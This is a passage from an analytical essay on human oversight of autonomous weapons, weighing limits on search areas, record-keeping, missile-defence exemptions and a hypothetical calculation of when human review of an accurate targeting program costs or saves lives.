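Baum and Laux treat limits that a person sets in advance as a different kind of control, where the question is whether the limits are narrow enough. They count setting limits as continuing involvement only if people can inspect how the system behaves and then revise them. This is difficult with a weapon that usually destroys itself and its records when it attacks. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned what the Russian drone was looking for because they could still read its computer.

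A weapon could leave a record by transmitting its last images just before impact, when revealing its position no longer matters much. A weapon that can do this can often also send an image a minute earlier and wait for an answer, so a designer who meets the condition on records has already built much of what human approval requires.

Without a link to the weapon, the commander has to rely on known error rates and tight limits on where and when it may search. On a road full of timber lorries, the weapon would need an extremely low false-alarm rate, confirmed by a recent test.

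### The cost of strict conditions

Strict conditions can also cause deaths, so the House bill is right to exempt missile defence, where there is no time for a long review. But the exemption should cover only the approval of each target, because crews still need to know how often their system misclassifies aircraft, as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed.

When a machine is very accurate, human review can lead to more deaths than it prevents. Suppose 99% of a program's nominations are correct, so 1,000 of them contain 990 launchers and 10 other vehicles. The careful reviewer from the earlier arithmetic, who accepts 90% of correct nominations and 20% of false ones, would prevent eight mistaken strikes but also reject 99 launchers. If each launcher that escaped killed two people and each mistaken strike killed three, the review would save 24 lives and lead to 198 deaths. For the program whose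 nominations are only two-thirds correct, the same review of 1,000 nominations would save about 800 lives and lead to about 133 deaths.

The death tolls are hypothetical, and a commander may not legally skip a feasible check because fewer people would die overall. But the calculation shows that applying the same review to every program could do serious harm.

Defenders of strict conditions rightly answer that a commander needs to know that the program is 99% accurate before relying on it. The figure could fall within days if the enemy built better decoys or if most of the launchers were already gone. Only a force that keeps measuring its errors can tell when it is safe to relax the other conditions. Another Senate proposal is too loose by that standard, because it would exempt weapons from some reviews if the defense secretary determines that they are "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives,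 people supervise them continuously, and Congress doesn't object. Congress could reasonably ask to see the error rates before allowing an exemption.

Reviewers can also adapt to a more accurate program. If it is right 99% of the time, they should overrule it only on strong contrary evidence, such as a recent photograph of children in the yard or a match with the no-strike list. Very few launchers would escape because of such checks.
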